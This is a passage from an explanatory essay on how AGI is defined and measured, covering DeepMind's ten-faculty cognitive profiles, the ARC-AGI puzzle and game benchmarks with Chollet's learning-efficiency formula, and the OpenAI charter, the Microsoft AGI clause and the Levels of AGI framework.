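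The drawback is that the same model then seems more or less intelligent depending on the software around it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3. The later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, but only with a special setup, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Burnell and colleagues compare judging a model this way to concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

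Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures its ability to search instead of its memory for history. Burnell and colleagues say that whether to allow tools should be decided for each test, and that people in the comparison sample should at least have the same tools as the system.

Giving the system and the human sample the same tools does not make the comparison equal. A code interpreter helps a model that programs well far more than it helps an adult who has never programmed. That advantage matters when judging how useful the product is, but it makes the result hard to interpret as a score for planning or arithmetic. Testing the system with and without the tool would measure both its usefulness and its unaided ability, provided that the tool can be removed.

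### From test scores to percentiles

The protocol has three stages. First, evaluators test the system on many tasks, each aimed at a particular ability. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training. An independent third party should audit the tasks and the results. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, and some should be easy for people, because AI systems sometimes fail at these.

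Second, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and response format. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education (equivalent to a US high-school degree). Burnell and colleagues chose this group because real-world situations require knowledge and abilities that people usually develop by adulthood and through formal education.

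Third, evaluators combine the task results within each faculty and calculate what percentage of the human sample the system outperforms. These percentages form the cognitive profile. Evaluators should also report the profile's uncertainty, since a system's results can vary widely when it repeats the same task.

Suppose system A is at the 99th percentile in nine faculties and the 30th in learning, while system B is at the 55th percentile in all ten.

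| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Nine faculties | 99th percentile | 55th percentile |
| Learning | 30th percentile | 55th percentile |
| Average | 92.1 | 55 |
| Faculties below the human median | 1 | 0 |

System A has by far the higher average, but Burnell and colleagues would say that it has significant cognitive weaknesses and is likely to struggle in some real-world situations. System B matches at least half the sample in every faculty. A's profile is also odd, because problem solving relies heavily on learning from the material at hand. A system could be at the 99th percentile in problem solving and the 30th in learning if the problem-solving tests involved little learning, or if its weakness was in retaining what it learned.

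Burnell and colleagues don't say which profile would make a system an AGI. They want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions even about a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. System A might already count as an AGI for Genewein and colleagues, who require median human performance on only *most* cognitive tasks.

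Scoring above the median in every faculty is also much harder than matching an average person. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would manage it. Human abilities do correlate, but even if every pair correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, only one person in 11 would be above the median in all ten. Under the same assumptions, about three people in four would fall below the 30th percentile in at least one faculty, so a weakness like System A's would be common among people. Reporting how uneven the people's profiles are would help readers judge whether a machine's profile is unusually uneven.

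Even so, the 30th percentile could hide a more serious gap. A system might be excellent at five kinds of learning and incapable of the sixth, and a combined learning score would hide this, just as GPT-5's 57% total hid its zero for memory storage. Percentiles can also exaggerate a small gap. If 95% of adults answer every question correctly, a system that makes one mistake falls in the bottom 5%. Evaluators could avoid both problems by publishing the raw scores for each ability next to the percentiles.

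The human baseline can also change. Genewein and colleagues point out that better technology and education make people more capable, so a system could fall in the ranking without getting any worse. They therefore compare AI systems with today's humans.

### The Kaggle competition

The framework's profiles describe hypothetical systems, because good tests for many of the abilities did not exist. According to Burnell and colleagues, the biggest gaps were in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. On March 17, 2026, DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, invited the public to design tests for these five. They offered $200,000 in prizes, with $10,000 for each of the two best entries per faculty and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. Entries closed on April 16.

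Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games, was one of the winners for executive functions. One of its two designers describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the Farm Games, players can gather resources by hand each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, so they may have to abandon the farm. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Haiku kept building a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It called this "a critical mistake" and then wrote, "I must finish what I started".

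The Battle Games resemble Pokémon, with hidden rules about which creatures beat which. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B found an ideal match-up on its third turn but spent many more turns confirming that the others were worse. When it committed to that match-up, at around turn 13, the rules reversed. The designer attributes this behavior to poor working memory and poor flexibility. The game can't easily distinguish between the two, and over-cautious exploration would produce similar results.

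The designer tested only five people, all of whom found the Battle Games trivial. This is good evidence that the games are easy for some people, but five is too small a sample to estimate percentiles. Even in a sample of 1,000, only about ten people would be above the 99th percentile.

Another entry, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, tests planning by asking models to assign employees to shifts. A conventional program calculates the best possible schedule, and *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) reports how close each model came on a scale from 0 to 100:

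| Model | Small schedules | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 came last of these four models on small and medium schedules but second on large ones, so the ranking for "planning" depends on the size of the problem. The score also compares models with a perfect schedule, not with people. Few people could plan thousands of shifts without software, and a model that could run the scheduling program would get the best answer without planning anything itself.

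There is less information about the overall winners. *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on the software tools site nocode.tech, reports that the results came out on June 1 and that one of the four top prizes went to GAUGE, which tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also reports that commenters on the forum Hacker News dismissed another winner as AI-generated. That accusation alone does not discredit the benchmark, since an AI-written test could still measure an ability well, but it shows why Burnell and colleagues ask for independent audits.

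Testing metacognition is difficult because a model's stated confidence may be unrelated to how it acts. Turn Bench's designers also entered a metacognition test, and one of the designers suggests using bets to address this problem. Suppose a model wins $1 for a right answer, loses $4 for a wrong one and gets nothing for abstaining. Answering makes money on average only if the model's chance of being right is above 80%. If a model that is trying to win as much as possible says it is 60% sure and answers anyway, it is either misreporting its confidence or not using it.

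*The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) also compares models' confidence with their accuracy, using five measures on a benchmark that Kaggle hosts. Oliveira describes the result as "not a validated metacognition scale". This caveat is sensible because matching confidence to accuracy is only one of the ten abilities that Burnell and colleagues list under metacognition.

DeepMind does not appear to have published a full profile of a real system by early December 2026. In Kelly (2026), *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, a co-author of the framework introduced DeepMind's next public test, a set of 544 simple prompts that test how reliable language models are. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, explains that the aim is to see whether a model gets the questions right every time. A model that is right 95% of the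 time on a question has only about a 60% chance of being right ten times in a row. The test addresses variation between attempts, but it does not produce a profile of the ten faculties.

### How Legg's two definitions fit together

Shane Legg co-authored both this framework and the 2007 goal-based definition. In an earlier interview with Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he explained how his thinking had changed. He said the mathematical work had made clear to him that intelligence is the ability to perform well across many domains and tasks. But it left the reference machine as "a free parameter", so somebody had to decide which environments counted most.

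Legg thinks the most natural choice is human intelligence in a human-like environment. People know that human intelligence exists and has changed the world, and a machine that matched it would transform the economy. One could therefore choose a reference machine that gives more weight to the kinds of environments people live in. Leike and Hutter's finding that the measure is subjective still stands. Legg accepts that a choice is necessary and gives practical reasons for his.

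On this view, intelligence still means success, and the faculties help organise the tests. Legg told Patel that an AGI is a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do, which is closer to a task-based definition than to a required list of faculties. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he calls this level "minimal AGI" and reserves "full AGI" for the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies.

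Legg's own test for AGI has a step that the 2026 protocol lacks. After a system passes a broad set of tests, people deliberately look for something that humans can typically do and the system cannot. If they find nothing after a real effort, Legg would call the system an AGI for all practical purposes. Adding this step would strengthen the framework, because the search could find a failure that fits none of the ten faculties. Walsh could also use the search to present his eight-year-old's task.

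### Whether these are the right ten

Burnell and colleagues call their list a starting point, not a definitive account of cognition. A different list could change the verdict on the same system. They acknowledge that learning and memory are closely linked and may be hard to separate in tests. If they merged the two and averaged the percentiles, system A's 30th in learning and 99th in memory would become about 65th, and A would then be above the human median in every faculty.

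The boundaries between other faculties are also unclear. Burnell and colleagues note that psychologists often treat selective attention, and sometimes metacognitive control, as an executive function. Mathematics appears under both reasoning and problem solving. Tests meant to isolate one faculty often depend on another, as Raven's puzzles depend on vision. The case for ten separate scores would be stronger if tests of the same faculty agreed more closely with each other than with tests of other faculties.

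The list is also based on humans. Burnell and colleagues expect that some human abilities will be irrelevant to machines, and that machines will develop abilities the list does not cover. Some machines can already generate images natively or perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Genewein and colleagues add that AI systems can copy their memories perfectly and share what they learn with other copies. An organisation run by such copies might be very capable for reasons that no human profile would capture.

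*Pathways to AGI* (2026) raises the broader problem that human competence is itself varied and depends on context. It recommends asking which parts of that competence AI systems replicate, scale up or bypass. A profile of faculties can help show what a system replicates, but it reveals little about a system that does a task in a way no person could. This is a serious weakness in a general measure of intelligence, but it matters less for the question Burnell and colleagues ask, which is whether a machine can do everything a human mind can.

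They are more cautious about what the scores mean for real work. They expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle with people, but they say that researchers still need to demonstrate these links. The ten faculties leave out creativity, willingness to take risks and speed, although speed can determine whether a self-driving car is safe. Anyone planning to use a system for a particular job should still test it on that job. The Turn Bench designer likewise writes that decades of evidence link people's test results to professional success, but that there is little such evidence for language models and his own games do not provide it.

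## Efficiency at learning new skills

Learning is one of ten faculties in DeepMind's framework, but in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, treated it as nearly the whole of intelligence. He defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". He also published a set of visual puzzles to test for it, which became the first version of ARC-AGI.

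### Why skill is not intelligence

A person who plays chess well is probably intelligent, because she had to learn the game with abilities that would also help her learn other things. Chollet argues that this inference fails for machines, because developers can "buy" skill for a machine by building in knowledge, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or by giving it more practice.

OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. But it could only play a version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions took only days to find reliable ways to beat it.

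Chollet also describes a simple program that stores a good action for every situation it has seen. In a new situation, it copies the action stored for the most similar situation. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game, but it would be no better at coping with anything unfamiliar.

Chollet thinks people confuse intelligence with its products. An engineer who works out how to solve one type of IQ puzzle, and writes a program for it, has used intelligence, but the program is no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes a proof. A machine that learns may be intelligent, but its final score doesn't show whether it is. He accepts that skill is the right thing to measure if the only goal is a chess program.

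### The terms of the formula

Chollet separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces for a particular task. With a game-playing neural network, for example, the training algorithm belongs to the learner and the finished network is the skill program. For a fixed level of skill, the learner's intelligence is:

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \cdot \frac{GD}{P + E}\right]$$

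The last three terms compare program lengths using Kolmogorov complexity, the same measure as in Legg and Hutter's formula. The "solution" to a task is the shortest program that performs it well enough.

- The *scope* is the set of tasks T that the learner can master and that somebody values. $\theta_T$ is the skill that counts as solving a task, and $\omega_T$ is the value of solving it.
- C is a curriculum, the sequence of situations, responses and feedback that the learner goes through, and $P_C$ is its probability. Only curricula that end in success count, so a learner that succeeds half the time loses about half its score.
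- P stands for *priors*, the share of the solution that the learner contains before training. Irrelevant knowledge hardly affects it.
- E stands for *experience*, the relevant information that each example offers and the learner has not yet absorbed, added up and divided by the length of the solution.
- GD stands for *generalization difficulty*, the share of the solution that is still missing when one has both the initial learner and the simplest program that handles the training examples.

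Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. Suppose the point at −0.75 has the label "false" and the point at 0.15 has the label "true". The short rule "everything above zero is true" fits both. If a new point at −0.1 turns out to be true, the rule fails, but a longer program that stores the examples and copies the nearest one gets it right. A task has no generalization difficulty if the simplest program that fits the examples also works in the test. (Chollet's wording describes the term as the share of the solution that the training program explains, but his equation gives the unexplained share, which is what the argument needs.)

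A learner's experience includes only the examples it needs, not every example it is given. If a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first ten of a hundred examples, only those ten count as experience, while all hundred count for a slow learner that needs them all.

### The same score after ten examples and after ten thousand

Suppose two systems reach the same score on a task, one after ten examples and the other after ten thousand. Both start with a tenth of the solution, and the generalization difficulty is 0.5. On average, each example contains new information equal to 0.09 of the solution.

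The fast learner absorbs all of it, so its experience is 10 × 0.09 = 0.9. The slow learner absorbs very little each time and needs the same information again and again, so its experience is 10,000 × 0.09 = 900. If the value and the skill level are both set at 1, the fast learner gets 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5 for this task, and the slow learner gets 0.5 / 900.1, or about 0.0006. (Ten thousand examples would probably also cover more of the test, which would lower the slow learner's result further.)

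If the fast learner instead starts with nine tenths of the solution, two examples are enough to supply the rest. Priors and experience still add up to about 1, because the formula treats a bit of built-in knowledge like a bit of experience. But the initial system lacks only a tenth of the solution, so generalization difficulty and the result can each be at most 0.1.

| System | Examples needed | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Result |
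|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 10,000 | 0.1 | 900 | 0.5 | about 0.0006 |
| Fast learner with most of the solution built in | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | at most 0.1 | at most 0.1 |
| System with the whole solution built in | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who only counted examples would put the last system first.

Nobody can compute these terms exactly, for the same reason that nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's score. The choice of reference machine affects priors and generalization difficulty less than it affects Legg and Hutter's weights, because both terms are ratios of program lengths, and a fixed number of extra bits barely changes a ratio when the programs are long. The choice affects experience more, because experience is a sum of differences, one from each step.

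Chollet's larger disagreement with Legg and Hutter is about scope. He rejects a single absolute scale and argues that tests of general intelligence have to use human tasks and human performance as their reference. Someone still has to decide how much each task is worth, a choice he calls subjective.

### Puzzles with a hidden rule

In one of Chollet's puzzles, the input grid contains part of a diagonal line and a red obstacle. In the output grid, the line continues until it hits the obstacle and then bounces off. The solver sees a few such pairs, works out the rule, and then has to produce the complete output grid for a new input, with every cell correct.

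The first version, ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 puzzles with different rules and an average of 3.3 worked examples each. Chollet kept 200 of the puzzles private. The puzzles contain no words or everyday symbols and are meant to need only "core knowledge", which some developmental psychologists consider innate. It includes the assumptions that objects persist and that some objects pursue goals, as well as a grasp of small numbers and basic geometry.

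This design holds two terms of the formula roughly constant, because everyone gets the same few examples and knowing more than the basics gives no advantage. Developers cannot build in the answers to the private puzzles, because neither they nor the solver have seen them.

To check that the puzzles could be solved, Chollet first gave them to three people with high IQs, who between them solved every one. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) cites a larger study by LeGris and colleagues, who collected attempts from 316 people on the 400 public evaluation puzzles.

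In 2020, the winner of the first competition solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which also reviews earlier versions, reports that making language models larger did little to help. In 2024, the best competition entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model adjusts its weights during the test. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, then made the breakthrough. By September 2026, *PotARCin* (2026), a paper on what these scores mean, described ARC-AGI-1 as nearly saturated.

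Chollet and Mike Knoop, the founders of ARC Prize, did not conclude that AGI had arrived. The foundation held that the puzzles had pinpointed when AI systems that can reason first appeared, but ARC Prize (2025) wrote that AGI would still need new ideas.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its rules have several steps or depend on what a symbol stands for. The more than 400 untrained people who tested it needed about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. The best competition entry of 2025, from a team at NVIDIA, scored 24%.

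A year later, Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25% on the private puzzles. Faisal reports that four teams passed the 85% required for the Grand Prize. Competitors have to work offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four graphics processors for twelve hours. Several AI agents independently wrote and tested programs to transform the grids, and another agent checked and revised the answers.

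By then the organisers had doubts about what high scores on the first two versions meant. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think worked on ARC-AGI-2, its reasoning described green as 3 and magenta as 6, as ARC does, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. Developers can have a model invent similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't help much if they closely resemble the public ones.

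The foundation also concluded that reasoning models work well only where they have enough knowledge and an exact way to check answers. In early 2026, it argued that human reasoning is not limited in this way.

### Games without instructions

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. The 110 private games are harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different from them.

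The human testers were 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve all of them. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

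The score for each level depends on how many actions the AI needs, compared with a roughly median person among those who finished the level. The foundation divides the person's number of actions by the AI's and squares the result. If the person needed 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI gets (10/20)² = 25% for the level, and if it needs 100, it gets 1%. In practice, evaluators stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions. Later levels count for more, and a small bonus for beating the human baseline can't make up for unfinished levels.

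At launch, the best model scored 0.5%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 later stayed below 1% as well, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, give 7.78% as the best verified score in July. The September scores below come from ARC Prize and the December ones from Faisal:

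| 2026 | Model | Plain setup | With reasoning preserved between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The test setup affects scores because a model without its earlier reasoning has to work out again why it made a move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol improved when it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories. In one game, it solved all six levels, while no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

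These settings are useful for many kinds of work, so they give the model little help that is specific to the games. Other software can contain much more of its developers' knowledge. Before launch, the foundation hired researchers to build software around a model using three of the public games. With one such program, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a third game it scored 0% with or without the program. The improvement illustrates Chollet's worry that a system's skill can come from its developers' knowledge instead of its own ability to learn. Zeng and colleagues' 99% is for the public games, on which a program that replays human moves gets 100%. The foundation does not accept any score on those games as evidence of progress towards AGI.

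Scores were lower in the offline competition, which Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. The $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 is still unclaimed. Frieder's entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training its weights on the test games. It tested ideas with short runs of actions and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the ideas it had ruled out.

According to Faisal, the organisers linked these results to AI's recent mathematical proofs, which they think need the same abilities to plan, remember, explore and find goals. They are now developing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. The foundation describes the series as a measure of the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so a new version follows each one that is solved.

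### Models that have read much of the internet

To apply the formula to a language model, one has to decide when its learning starts. All the text used in training counts as experience if learning starts with the untrained network, but contributes to the model's priors if it starts with the released model. Experience and priors are both in the denominator, but a released model may also already contain most of the solution to a task, which lowers the generalization difficulty by an amount nobody can calculate.

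Chollet anticipated part of this problem. He thought it impractical to measure prior knowledge fully, and recommended comparing only systems with similar priors. He also wrote that a test based on core knowledge should not be used for AI systems with more built-in knowledge than that. This rule would exclude a model trained on much of the internet.

The foundation now applies a looser rule. Its official leaderboard is for general-purpose models that nobody has specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3. The foundation compares these models to people walking into the testing centre for the first time, which seems fair, because adults also arrive with decades of experience. But the leaderboard measures whether a system can handle something its developers did not prepare it for, not how little information it needed to become that capable. Outsiders also cannot always tell whether a company has trained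 its model on similar games.

Smaller systems come closer to what Chollet had in mind. CompressARC, which ARC Prize honoured in 2025, trains on one puzzle at a time with no other data, and solves roughly 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small model from scratch on only ARC puzzles in an hour and a half. He argues that ARC-AGI-1 is still unsolved as a test of learning from little data.

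In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger relied on priors instead. Their program has no neural network and needs no pretraining, but it contains hand-built detectors for patterns based on core knowledge. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle.

Under Chollet's rules, a fair comparison of efficiency requires both systems to reach the same level of skill. The small systems use very little data, but they have not reached Astra's level, and nobody knows how much relevant information Astra has used. The rules therefore do not allow the conclusion that the small systems are more intelligent than Astra.

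### How closely the tests follow the formula

The first two versions of ARC-AGI count correct answers after a fixed number of examples, so they measure skill under controlled conditions rather than efficiency. *PotARCin* also questions whether a solver that gets the right grid has learned a rule it could reuse in closely related cases. Chollet's formula defines skill as an average over all the situations a task can produce, whereas most puzzles have only one test grid.

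ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the formula because it counts how many actions a player needs while learning. In 2019, Chollet had suggested an interactive test that would score solvers by how much feedback they needed. But an action is only a rough unit of experience, since a player can learn much more from some moves than from others. The count also includes both the actions used to explore a game and those used to carry out a plan.

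This score leaves out the cost of a model's reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% at a cost of $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while the human testers earned about $20 per game they solved. Chollet's formula also leaves out computing costs, although he says that other definitions could include them. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots the cost next to the score. In the plain setup, Astra cost less to run when it reasoned more. It scored 62.7% for about $26,000 at the highest reasoning effort and 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium effort, which cost more because it needed more moves.

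None of the tests measures generalization difficulty directly. The closest thing is a check the foundation used when designing the games. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate programs, the games were probably too similar. Chollet admitted in 2019 that he had not shown that success on ARC predicts success at anything else.

### One ability, or success over a range of tasks

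Chollet's formula requires success at a range of tasks, as goal-based definitions do. But success alone is not enough. Block's lookup table, which Legg and Hutter count as intelligent, scores zero under Chollet's formula because it has nothing left to generalise. (Wang's definition excludes it too.)

The definition is therefore best understood as a cognitive one that lists a single ability. Success at tasks is the evidence that a system has learned something. But the definition also depends partly on what is inside the system, because two machines could give identical answers after identical examples even if one contained the answers all along.

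Learning efficiency alone may not be enough to define AGI. To keep the formula simple, Chollet resets the learner before each new task, so a system that never remembered anything from one task to the next could still score well. Hendrycks and colleagues would give the same system no points for long-term memory storage. Chollet also sets aside abilities such as reading and writing because he argues that an efficient learner could easily acquire them.

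*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. That seems right. A proposal that LeCun co-wrote also emphasises how fast a system adapts. Speed of learning matters when the work keeps changing, but less when the work stays the same. A hospital that hires a surgeon wants to know how well she operates, and only cares how quickly she learned when it needs her to learn a new procedure.

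## Performance on tasks and paid work

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

### What the charter leaves open

Applying this definition requires deciding how to count work. Suppose an economy consists of nine clerks who earn $40,000 a year each and one surgeon who earns $600,000. A system that outperforms only the clerks can do 90% of the jobs, but those jobs account for 37.5% of the wages. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, would say that "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI, has arrived once AI can pass his "Economic Turing Test" for half of all jobs, weighted by money. As *Pathways to AGI* explains, an AI agent passes the test for a job if it does the work and gets hired without revealing that it is an AI.

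Whether a system qualifies also depends on which year's work counts. In 1800 most people worked on farms, and machines now outperform people at most of that work, but nobody calls those machines AGI. The charter could mean the work of 2018, which is a fixed list of jobs, or whatever people are paid to do at the time, which changes as machines take over old jobs and people find new ones.

The charter doesn't specify which humans the systems have to outperform. *Pathways to AGI* points out that definitions like this could mean the best person at each task, someone picked at random, or an average of everyone. A translation program can easily beat a random adult and still lose to a professional translator. The charter also sets no threshold for "highly autonomous", so it is unclear whether a system qualifies if someone has to check its work every hour. It doesn't limit cost either. A system that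 kept better accounts than any accountant, but cost ten times as much, could satisfy the charter without replacing anyone.

It also matters whether a definition requires machines to do the work or only to be able to do it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which adopts a definition close to the charter's, cites a large 2023 survey of experts. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which the report describes as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Changing the wording of a question about the same milestone shifted the answers by 10 to 15 years.

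### AGI in the Microsoft agreement

These gaps became a practical problem when OpenAI put the term into a contract. In 2019 it announced an investment from Microsoft and said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Under the partnership, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) observes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that such an agreement needs a more concrete definition than the charter's.

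In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial threshold the year before. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. On this reading, someone would have had to judge whether the systems could earn that much, because OpenAI did not have to earn it first.

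A total is a strange threshold for intelligence because it depends on how long a product has been sold. A product that earned $10 billion a year would reach $100 billion in ten years without improving. *Pathways to AGI* makes a similar objection, and adds that a contractual threshold changes the companies' incentives even when the technology stays the same. OpenAI stood to gain if AGI was declared early, and Microsoft if it was declared late.

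Under new terms that Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. The declaration mattered less than before because Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI. The announcement did not give the panel a definition to apply. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed.

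Two months later they dropped the condition. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published on April 27, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison concluded that the clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same. So when Brockman said in September 2026 that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, no payment depended on the claim under the published terms.

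### Levels of AGI

*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) replaces a single threshold for AGI with a grid. The grid rates systems by performance, which is how well they do tasks compared with people, and by generality, which is the range of tasks they can do that well.

Their examples date from 2023 and need updating. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the leading public models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same coding and optimisation tasks. That puts the models at least at the second level, "Competent", for this kind of work. The models' overall level is harder to judge, because they still fail at most of the freelance projects researchers have given them.

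| Level | Compared with people | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculators | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks online |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri; leading models of late 2026 on many coding tasks | Arguably Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra |
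| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly; the image generator DALL-E 2 | No clear case |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue; the Go program AlphaGo | No clear case |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes; the chess engine Stockfish | No clear case |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill, which makes them much stricter than percentiles of all adults. Suppose one adult in 20 can write Portuguese, and a program writes it better than 96% of all adults. The program beats the 95% who can't write it but only a fifth of those who can, so it is at the 20th percentile and falls short of Competent. The same program would look excellent against the broader human sample in DeepMind's later framework of ten faculties.

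A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the best chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, and so classified them as "Emerging AGI".

People who disagree about whether a system is AGI may agree about what it can do and disagree only about which of these levels deserves the name. In 2023, the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models were already AGIs because they could discuss so many topics and do so many tasks. Morris and colleagues place that definition at Emerging, Legg's (a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do) at Competent, and OpenAI's at Exceptional.

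The grid classifies systems by their capabilities rather than their processes, so an AGI doesn't have to think as people do or be conscious. Morris and colleagues suggest that AGI may not need to imitate the brain, since transformers have succeeded without learning as humans do. They acknowledge that measures of process might become useful with better methods for examining models' internal workings.

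An AGI does not have to be in use either. Lawyers, regulators or customers may keep a system out of a job for reasons unrelated to its ability, so it is enough to demonstrate that ability, though the demonstration should resemble real use. DALL-E 2 drew better than most people, which put it at the Expert level, but many users could not write the prompts that produced its best work, so in practice it may only have been Competent.

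Morris and colleagues do not require physical work, and they suspect that OpenAI did not mean to include it in the charter either, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021. They treat autonomy separately, on a scale that runs from a tool under full human control to an independent agent. A system with Exceptional abilities could therefore be used only as a tool. It is less clear whether that system would count as AGI under the charter, because "highly autonomous" is part of the charter's definition.

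The framework has no benchmark and does not specify which tasks one should contain. It is also inconsistent about how many tasks a system has to pass. The grid requires a given level on "most" tasks, but in the discussion of testing the expected proportion is "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. A system that reached the 50th percentile on 70% of tasks would be a Competent AGI by the first standard but probably not by the second. The requirement that a general system be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help is firmer, and it makes the framework partly a cognitive definition.

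### Definitions made of named tests

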